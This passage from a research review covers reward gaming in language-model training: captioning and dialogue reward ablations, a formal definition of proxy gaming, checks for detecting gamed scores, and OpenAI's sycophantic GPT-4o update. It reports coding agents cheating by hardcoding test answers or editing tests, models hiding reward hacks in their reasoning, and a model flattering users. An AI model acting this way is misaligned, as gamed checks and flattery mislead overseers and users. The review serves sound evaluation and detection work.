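- precision, the share of a caption's statements that are true and refer to something a person could point to in the image
- recall, the share of a reference caption's content that the new caption covers
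- language quality, a language model's rating of clarity, fluency and coherence, which counts only if the caption's length is within a set range

In the table, the preference score comes from comparing captions head to head, and higher is better.

| Training | Question answering | Correctness and completeness | Preference | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 43.3 | −34.0 | 131 |
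| Question answering only (CapRL) | 82.6 | 48.6 | −50.6 | 403 |
| All three *BalCapRL* rewards | 75.0 | 52.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Without precision | 73.6 | 41.2 | −13.8 | 163 |
| Without recall | 74.9 | 51.8 | −19.3 | 152 |
| Without language quality | 76.3 | 53.4 | −51.0 | 375 |

The question-answering reward made captions three times as long as the untrained model's, and less popular. The Apple researchers attribute the lower popularity to excessive length and poorer fluency. Their own model behaved much the same way without the language reward. It scored slightly higher than the full version on both measures of content, so someone who looked only at those would have thought the language reward useless.

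That run does not show whether the captions were badly written or just too long. The length limit worked by cancelling the language reward, so removing the reward also removed the limit. Another run suggests that much of the harm came from length. The researchers kept the language reward but raised the limit from two to three times the reference length. The average length rose to 313 and the preference score fell to −62.7. These scores are somewhat noisy, since the full version scored −12.0 in one comparison and −19.0 in another, but the fall of more than 40 points is much larger than that 7-point difference.

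*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) later added a length reward and extended the method to video. Captions earn the full length reward up to 2,048 tokens and none beyond 3,072. Without the length reward, captions grew throughout training and became repetitive, and the program had to cut off more than 30% of them. Adding the reward made captions shorter, and the model scored about as well on several video tests.

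Precision still fell when caption length was controlled. On one video test, training raised Qwen3-VL-4B's recall from 33.4 to 45.4 but lowered its precision from 89.4 to 82.3. On a test of how well captions describe objects, recall rose from 29.9 to 54.8 and precision fell from 80.3 to 70.6. Yang and colleagues say some of the apparent errors are valid details missing from the reference captions, while others are real mistakes, which become more likely as a caption gets longer.

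Other captioning studies describe both kinds of failure. *CCCaption* (2026) lists wordiness and severe hallucination among the problems reinforcement learning has brought to the field. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a model trained with a single overall score made fewer false statements but left out many more facts, because it had learned to say less.

### Dialogue studies that remove one reward at a time

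Several dialogue studies from 2026 also removed rewards one at a time, and they report less conflict. The most informative, which includes human ratings, is *Dual Hierarchical Dialogue Policy Learning for Legal Inquisitive Conversational Agents* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). It describes a system that questions attorneys like a US Supreme Court justice. The system's three rewards measured how relevant the attorney's next answer was to the outcome of the case, how much new information it contained, and how brief it was. People and a legal language model both rated the system's questions from 1 to 5.

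| Rewards | Moves the discussion forward (people) | Draws out new information (people) | Overall (people) | Overall (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 4.53 | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.34 |
| Without relevance | 4.26 | 4.42 | 4.17 | 4.28 |
| Without novelty | 4.32 | 4.37 | 4.17 | 4.29 |
| Without brevity | 4.05 | 4.05 | 3.92 | 4.31 |

Removing any of the rewards lowered every human rating, so no reward was reducing any quality that people rated. The human and automatic ratings differed on which reward mattered most. People rated the system without the brevity reward the worst of the four, while the language model rated it closest to the full system.

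Lin and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write the questions but did not change its weights, so the training could not harm the system's language. They trained only two small networks, each with fewer than 2 million parameters, to judge the attorney's last answer and choose the next move from a list that includes probing an assumption and presenting a hypothetical case. If reward training damages fluency, as the third view holds, leaving the language model unchanged is one way to avoid the damage. A badly chosen reward could still lead the system to pick the wrong moves.

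Most of the other studies have only automatic scores:

- *PersuaRL* (2026) trained a Qwen model to discuss insurance, with five rewards. The full set gave the best overall results, mostly on scores that compare the model's replies with reference replies.
- *Discourse Coherence and Response-Guided Context Rewriting for Multi-Party Dialogue Generation* (2026) used Qwen3-8B to rewrite group conversations so that a reply would be easier to generate. Removing either coherence or reply quality from the training preferences made the results worse.
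- *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded a search assistant for finding useful information and for choosing the right kind of action, such as asking the user to clarify. Removing either reward lowered performance.
- *CharDuplex* (2026) trained a spoken dialogue model to stay in character and take turns at the right moment. Removing the timing rewards made turn-taking slightly worse and did not meaningfully improve the model's performance in character.

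These results show that the rewards were useful together, but they provide little evidence of what each would do alone. When researchers remove one of five rewards, the other four still limit how far the model can go wrong. The coverage-only teacher bot had no other rewards to limit it. A score based on resemblance to a human reply also mixes coverage and coherence, so a lower score doesn't show which one got worse.

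*One Model, Multiple Goals* (2026) found clearer signs of conflict in a shopping assistant. Its method adjusts the reward weights to suit the conversation. Without this adjustment, naturalness fell from 1.65 to 0.97, while coverage fell only from 1.57 to 1.48. Training the model to reason and to write its replies in one stage also gave worse results than doing so in two, which the researchers took as a sign that the two goals conflict.

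### What a larger model changes

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tested larger tutor models that they had not trained, which allows a direct comparison of model sizes. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the student's solve gain rose from 11.3 points with the 7-billion-parameter tutor to 38.7 with the 72-billion-parameter one. But the share of conversations that gave away the solution also rose, from 29.3% to 61.0%, perhaps because the larger model could solve more of the problems. GPT-4o balanced the two measures better, with a gain of 33.1 points and a share of 35.2%. The small tutor trained with λ at 0.5 helped its student nearly as much as GPT-4o did and gave away fewer solutions, so the choice of reward reduced the trade-off more than model size did.

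Scaling looks more favourable in video captioning. With no caption training, moving from Qwen3-VL-4B to a version with 235 billion parameters raised recall from 33.4 to 39.5 and left precision almost unchanged, at 89.5. Training the small model on question answering instead raised its recall to 45.4 but lowered its precision. Better models may therefore reach higher recall at the same precision, but a strong coverage reward still raises recall while reducing precision.

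Of the losses in coherence, the collapse into fragments that ROUGE training caused in early summarisers seems to have shrunk most. In the newer experiments, only the caption model that ended up writing ":description" broke down in a comparable way, and its reward was a biased judge, not a coverage score. The evidence on readability is thin, though, since the tutor and factuality studies did not measure it separately. Larger models clearly still produce padding and irrelevant facts.

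No published study appears to have repeated the 2022 comparison on a large model, training separate copies for coverage, for coherence and for both, and asking people to rate all of them on the same passages. Macina, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a similar setting in *Book2Dial*, where language models played a teacher who knew a textbook section and a student who had seen only parts of it, such as its title and summary. They note that a teacher who answers with copied passages might make the conversation less coherent. Pairs of GPT-3.5 models did best on most of their criteria, but people still found invented facts and repetition. These models worked from prompts, without any reward training.

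## How to tell a better model from a gamed score

After training a dialogue model on a coverage score, a developer usually sees a higher score and has to find out what produced it. There are three possibilities:

- The model conveys more and is no worse in any other respect. A lighthouse bot that used to say "The keepers burned whale oil" might now say "Its lamp burned whale oil until 1902", which adds a date and still answers the question.
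- The model conveys more but loses something else, as when it answers the same question with the sentence about the storm.
- The score rises but the user learns nothing extra. The bot might end its replies with stray words like "the" and "in", which match the passage by chance.

In the first case, the developer can release the model. In the second, someone has to decide whether the gain is worth the loss, and in the third, the score needs changing. All three cases may occur in different replies from the same model, and an average over those replies can hide this.

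### A formal definition of gaming

In symbols, with P as the proxy and Q as the true quality, the strict definition of gaming by Laidlaw and colleagues has two conditions:

1. Across the original model's replies, P and Q have a correlation r that is above 0.
2. After training on P, the model's average Q is lower than the original model's.

The paper's main example is a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. Cars trained to raise it learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast but left everyone else waiting. The researchers also trained a language model on a small reward model's score, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for Q. The original model's Q was 16.37. Training without any restraint lowered it to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81.

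To apply the definition to coverage, a developer first has to choose Q, such as the share of the passage's facts that a reader can state after the conversation. Before training the bot on ROUGE-1, the developer scores a few hundred of its conversations with that metric, tests the readers, and checks that the two results tend to rise together. If readers do worse after the training, the bot has gamed the score.

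If Q is the overall usefulness of the conversation, the storm reply can count as gaming too. A bot that gains 0.2 in coverage and loses 0.4 in coherence is less useful if the two matter equally, but the definition doesn't specify whether they do. The definition also excludes a bot whose ROUGE-1 score doubles while readers learn as much as before, although the developer would want to know about that.

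Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a large enough rise in P guarantees a rise in Q, provided the model has not changed too much:

(rise in Q) / σ_Q ≥ (1/r) × [(rise in P) / σ_P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here σ_Q and σ_P are the standard deviations of Q and P across the original model's replies. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the fine-tuned model has moved from the original, and it grows faster than KL divergence when rare replies become common.

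The correlation r is usually too low for a developer to use this to confirm an improvement without measuring Q again. If χ² is 1, P can rise by at most one standard deviation. With r at 0.9, any rise above 0.44 standard deviations guarantees a gain in Q, but with r at 0.2 the rise would have to exceed 0.98. Question-answering F1 had a correlation of only 0.20 with human relevance ratings in the summarising study by Scialom and colleagues. For scores like that, someone has to check the quality directly.

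### Eight checks

| Step | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, damage some text and rescore it | Faults that the score ignores | Faults that nobody thought to introduce |
| During training, plot the score against a trusted one | When further training stops helping | Anything the trusted score also misses |
| Use held-out metrics of a different kind | Whether the gain is peculiar to the trained score | Which score is right when they disagree |
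| Have people answer questions from the dialogue alone | Whether the information reached a reader | Whether the bot answered the reader's own questions |
| Compare models at equal length | Whether the gain is more than extra words | How much reading users will accept |
| Measure the copying rate | Whether the model reuses the source's sentences | Whether a copied sentence was a good reply |
| Compare several judges | That at least one judge is wrong | A bias that all the judges share |
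| Read samples | Faults that no score covers | Rare faults, and false statements the reader can't check |

### Before training: damaging the text

A score should fall when someone damages a text and stay about the same when someone rewords it harmlessly. ROUGE-1 fails both tests. It ignores word order, so shuffling a text's words doesn't lower its score, and it gives the reworded storm sentence less than half the reward of the copied one.

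In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran tests like these on scores that compare a batch of texts with a batch of human writing. They damaged 500 passages in nine ways and also paraphrased them. The table shows results for four of the scores, in standard deviations of each score between batches of human text. A useful score should be much higher for the damaged text than for the paraphrases.

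| Score | Harmless paraphrase | Contradictions added | Sentences reordered | Words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how unpredictable the text is to GPT-2) | 1.4 | 1.1 | 7.4 | 46.9 |
| MAUVE, using GPT-2 | 27.3 | 27.6 | 24.5 | 1.1 |
| MMD, using MiniLM | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| CHORD | 6.0 | 84.3 | 358 | 740 |

MAUVE and MMD compare numerical representations of texts, which come from a language model. With one model's representations, MAUVE scored contradictions no higher than paraphrases and hardly changed when the words were shuffled. With representations from a different model, ELECTRA, it scored 72.5 for shuffled words but still missed the contradictions. CHORD, the researchers' own metric, gives a 27-billion-parameter model a prompt about a passage's coherence and uses the model's internal state as the representation. It was the only one of the four to separate all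 nine kinds of damage from paraphrase. However, it compares whole batches, so it can't grade a single reply, and the tests used passages instead of conversations.

A simple way to test a dialogue metric is to damage a conversation by swapping two of the bot's replies, so that each follows the wrong question. The bot still conveys the same facts, so a coverage score should not change, but a coherence score should fall. The teacher bots' classifier learned from similar examples and would probably pass this test, so false or garbled replies would be a harder test for it.

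### During training: plotting the score against a trusted one

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on very simple rewards and checked it every 500 steps. For their trusted score, they used a 34-billion-parameter reward model to rate answers to 805 prompts.

The simplest reward was the number of words divided by 100. The trusted score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps, then fell for the rest of the run while the reward kept rising. In an earlier study of length rewards, training lasted at most 400 steps and only the improvement appeared. Kim and Seo then multiplied the length reward by the share of three-word sequences that were not repeats, which made the later fall smaller. Also multiplying by the answer's relevance to the question largely prevented the fall, although rewarding relevance alone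 did not improve the trusted score.

Their best reward scored answers to open-ended questions by the product of length, variety and relevance. For questions with a definite answer, it left out length and scored only variety and similarity to a reference answer. A teacher bot might need a similar distinction between "Tell me more" and "What did the lamp burn?"

A plot of this kind can also locate the proxy points used in constrained training, though sometimes there are none to find. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases in which true quality fell as soon as a program began selecting the replies that a proxy scored highest. Stopping early would not have helped in those cases, because the original model was already the best option.

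### After training: held-out metrics and human tests

A held-out metric is much less useful if it resembles the trained one. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, had a model write 20 translations of each sentence and used a metric to choose among them. They then scored the chosen translations with other metrics. These are the results for English to Chinese:

| How the program chose | COMET | COMETKiwi | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
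|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (the model's default translation) | 87.2 | 81.2 | 72.9 | 43.2 | 44.5 |
| By COMET | 88.4 | 82.0 | 72.6 | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| By BLEURT | 87.1 | 81.7 | 74.3 | 38.9 | 39.1 |

COMET, COMETKiwi and BLEURT are trained models, while chrF and BLEU count characters or words shared with a human translation. Choosing translations by COMET also raised scores on COMETKiwi, a closely related metric, so a researcher who held out only COMETKiwi would have seen an improvement. However, chrF and BLEU fell by three to four points. A good translation may use different words from the reference, so this fall doesn't prove that the translations got worse. But Pombal and colleagues also compared COMET with human ratings and found that it overrated the translations chosen with it.

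The same problem occurred with a language model as the judge. When one judge chose the translations from Chinese to English, the average grade it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET and chrF scores both fell. When a metric was used only to select the training data, the distortion was weaker and most of the other metrics also improved.

*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) evaluates its results more carefully than most work. It used one metric to select translations and five others to score them, and people also rated the English–Japanese ones. The five included BLEU and a version of chrF, but also XCOMET, which belongs to the same family as the selection metric.

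ROUGE-2 is hardly a held-out metric for a teacher bot trained on ROUGE-1. Question-answering overlap is a better choice, but copying raises it too. Having people answer questions from the dialogue avoids this problem, because it measures what a reader can find there. Cai and colleagues let people refer back to the conversation during the gap-filling test, so the results reflected what the dialogue contained rather than what people remembered. A second group who filled the gaps without seeing the conversation would have shown how many people could guess, much as the Summary Loop subtracted the score its gap-filling model could get by guessing.

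### After training: length and copying

Cutting every reply to the same number of words is a poor way to equalise length, because it leaves the longer replies unfinished. Retraining each model with the same length limit is fairer but takes a lot of compute. Dividing the score by the number of words takes little compute, but even a well-written long text may do worse on this measure, because the most important facts usually come first and later sentences add less.

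It helps to compare a model's score with that of a program that only prints the opening of the passage. The coverage-only teacher bot wrote about 108 words per conversation about news passages that averaged 130, and its ROUGE-1 score was 0.815. Without any conversation, printing the first 108 words of a 130-word passage would score 2 × 108 / (108 + 130), or about 0.91.

A developer can measure copying as the share of a reply's words that fall in stretches of, say, five or more words copied from the source. This share is 100% for both the storm sentence and "Its lamp burned whale oil until 1902", but only the second answers the question about the lamp. The developer therefore needs to compare the copying rate with a measure of coherence before treating copying as a fault.

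### After training: judges and samples

A model used as a judge can change its verdict when the same two texts are shown in a different order. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter model to choose between a good text and a damaged copy, showing each pair in both orders. In English, the judge chose the good text 81.5% of the time but gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63% of the pairs. When the damaged copy was longer because it repeated sentences, the judge preferred it in 3 of 40 English trials and 10 of 40 Hindi ones. The test used only 10 original texts per language, so these rates are rough. A developer can reduce the effect of order by running every comparison both ways and treating a changed verdict as a tie.

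When Pombal and colleagues looked at individual translations, COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for about 63% of them, even though they had used COMET to choose the translations. The conflict between the two metrics' averages came from roughly a third of the translations. A developer is therefore also likely to learn more from reading a few replies on which two scores conflict than from reading the same number at random.

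Reading random samples is still necessary because a fault that raises every score would not appear among the disagreements. If a fault affects 5% of replies, someone who reads 60 random replies has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it affects 1%, they would need to read about 300 for the same chance.

### The coverage-only teacher bot, word for word

On research abstracts, the coverage reward more than tripled question-answering F1, from 5.34 to 17.61, while the share of gaps that people could fill nearly doubled, from 30.5% to 57.5%. Readers benefited, but by less than the automatic score suggests.

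The average reply on abstracts also grew from 15.61 to 33.55 words. Dividing the percentage of gaps filled by the words per reply gives 1.95 percentage points per word for the baseline and 1.71 for the coverage-only bot. The table gives the same ratio for the other passages and an estimate of how many of each bot's words matched the passage, calculated from the average lengths and ROUGE-1 scores.

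| Bot | Points per word, Wikipedia | Points per word, news | Points per word, abstracts | Matching words, Wikipedia | Matching words, news | Matching words, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.93 | 1.73 | 1.95 | 82% | 71% | 75% |
| Coverage-only | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.71 | 87% | 90% | 90% |
| Coherence-only | 1.94 | 2.47 | 1.56 | 72% | 56% | 66% |
| Combined | 1.87 | 1.76 | 1.89 | 88% | 81% | 84% |

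The coverage-only bot conveyed slightly less per word than the baseline on every kind of passage, but with about 160 gaps per bot, each difference is about one standard error or less. The average lengths may also come from the bots' conversations with the student bot, while the gaps come from conversations with people.

Guessing could reverse the result, since people may have been able to fill some of the gaps without talking to any bot. Subtracting those gaps from both bots' totals lowers the baseline's result per word more, because its replies are shorter and its total is lower. On abstracts, the coverage-only bot conveys more per word if people could have guessed more than about 7% of the gaps. The threshold is 11% for Wikipedia and 3% for news. Nobody measured the guessing rate, but a few percent seems quite likely for famous names and recent news.

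The extra words were therefore nearly as useful as the baseline's own, not just padding. Still, most of the rise in ROUGE-1 came from length. On news, the coverage-only bot wrote about 2.2 times as much text as the baseline and matched about 2.8 times as many words of the passage.

The bot's copying also differed between kinds of passage. On Wikipedia, its ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores were almost equal (71.7 and 72.3), but on abstracts ROUGE-L was much lower (49.2, against 69.7 for ROUGE-2). ROUGE-L depends on word order across the whole text, so the bot was probably copying sentences from abstracts out of order. It may have learned to open with the sentence that begins "We introduce" or "We propose", which often comes in the middle of an abstract.

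Overall, the coverage-only bot's gain looks real, but it has drawbacks. Readers got more information but had about twice as much to read, and the replies on Wikipedia and news may have been less coherent. Cai and colleagues plotted coverage and coherence on 50 abstracts during training, but they measured both with the rewards themselves. Without a trusted score for comparison, the plot couldn't show whether training had gone on too long.

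### The coherence-only bot and its other judges

On abstracts, the coherence reward raised the classifier's score from 0.565 to 0.806 and also raised human coherence ratings, but readability fell from 2.55 to 2.26 and the overall rating from 1.40 to 1.25. The bot did not game the classifier if Q is coherence. If Q is overall quality, the result meets the second condition of the formal definition, since the score rose while quality fell, though a fall of 0.15 over 32 conversations could easily be chance. Nobody has checked the first condition, that the classifier's scores and overall quality rose together in the baseline's replies.

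Cai and colleagues also scored these bots with their second classifier and the search model that estimates relevance, neither of which had supplied the bots' rewards.

| Passages | Bot | Trained classifier | Second classifier | Search model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Coherence-only | 0.807 | 0.694 | 0.578 | 2.42 |
| | Combined | 0.617 | 0.630 | 0.556 | 2.26 |
| News | Coherence-only | 0.845 | 0.692 | 0.561 | 2.40 |
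| | Combined | 0.604 | 0.692 | 0.559 | 2.57 |
| Abstracts | Coherence-only | 0.806 | 0.547 | 0.576 | 1.82 |
| | Combined | 0.766 | 0.501 | 0.560 | 2.16 |

On news, the classifier used in training scored the coherence-only bot far above the combined bot. The second classifier scored the two equally, the search model scored them nearly equally, and people preferred the combined bot. Much of the coherence-only bot's lead was therefore probably specific to the score used in training, and the held-out metrics were enough to raise that suspicion. On abstracts, the held-out metrics would have missed the problem, because all three automatic scores were higher for the coherence-only bot even though people did not prefer it. Both classifiers were built on BERT, which may be one reason they agreed.

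Coverage scores can also underrate how much a bot teaches people. On news, the coherence-only bot scored below the baseline on ROUGE and on both question-answering scores, yet people filled 40.2% of the gaps after talking to it and 28.1% after talking to the baseline. The automatic scores may not have counted facts that the bot reworded but a reader could still recognise.

### Automatic detectors and their error rates

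Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tried to detect gaming directly in *EvilGenie*, which gave AI coding agents programming problems along with some of the tests that would check their solutions. An agent could cheat by writing the expected answers into its program or editing the tests. To catch this, the researchers held back up to 30% of the tests, had language models judge the finished programs, and reviewed the suspicious cases themselves.

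The hidden tests were an imperfect way to tell honest attempts from shortcuts. Nine solutions to clearly stated problems passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Four of these were honest attempts that failed only one hidden test. Three other programs passed every test with shortcuts that did not solve the general problem.

The language-model judges did better. In the 308 solutions by two of the agents, Gabor and colleagues counted 12 true cases of cheating. On clearly stated problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. On the few problems whose tests rejected some valid answers, it raised two false alarms and missed two cases. Twelve cases are too few to rank the better judges, and people did not review every solution that the judges passed, so the true number of misses may be higher. Cheating is also easier to detect in programming than in dialogue.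 A program that contains the test answers is clear evidence of cheating, but whether a sentence about a storm is a good reply can depend on the user.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) looks for loopholes in a reward by optimising a model's written instructions instead of its weights. One language model follows the instructions, and a second uses the resulting rewards to rewrite the instructions so that they earn a higher reward. After many rounds, anyone can read in the instructions what the reward has encouraged.

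In one of the three tasks, the model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then list reasons why each link might be invalid. The grader also saw those criticisms, so the model scored higher when it left them out. When optimised instructions caused frequent cheating, the instructions usually described the trick openly. Models trained by reinforcement learning also learned to cheat, but they mentioned the trick less consistently in their written reasoning. AI judges decided whether a reply had cheated and whether the text disclosed it. They agreed with human labels 88% of the time, compared with 93% agreement between two people.

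Biddulph and Carroll also had a language model delete the instructions that described cheating, which reduced the cheating and raised true quality. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls as this method. A developer could run the method on a coverage score before training a teacher bot, and might find an instruction such as "Copy the next sentence of the passage whatever the user asks". It would not reveal a collapse into fragments, because it doesn't change the model's weights. In most runs, the researchers also asked the second model to look for loopholes, which makes finding them easier, although a smaller test without that request still favoured the method.

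### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can run many of these checks and still release a worse model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

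The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. User feedback can favour agreeable replies, so the new reward probably also encouraged flattery.

Before the release, the company's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But that trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. The update had added those same ratings to training as a reward, so the trial was a weak check on whether the new reward had done harm. None of the evaluations used to approve a release measured flattery.

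Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. The company said it would add tests for flattery and give more weight to hands-on testing, and it committed to blocking a release over poor behaviour even when user trials look good.
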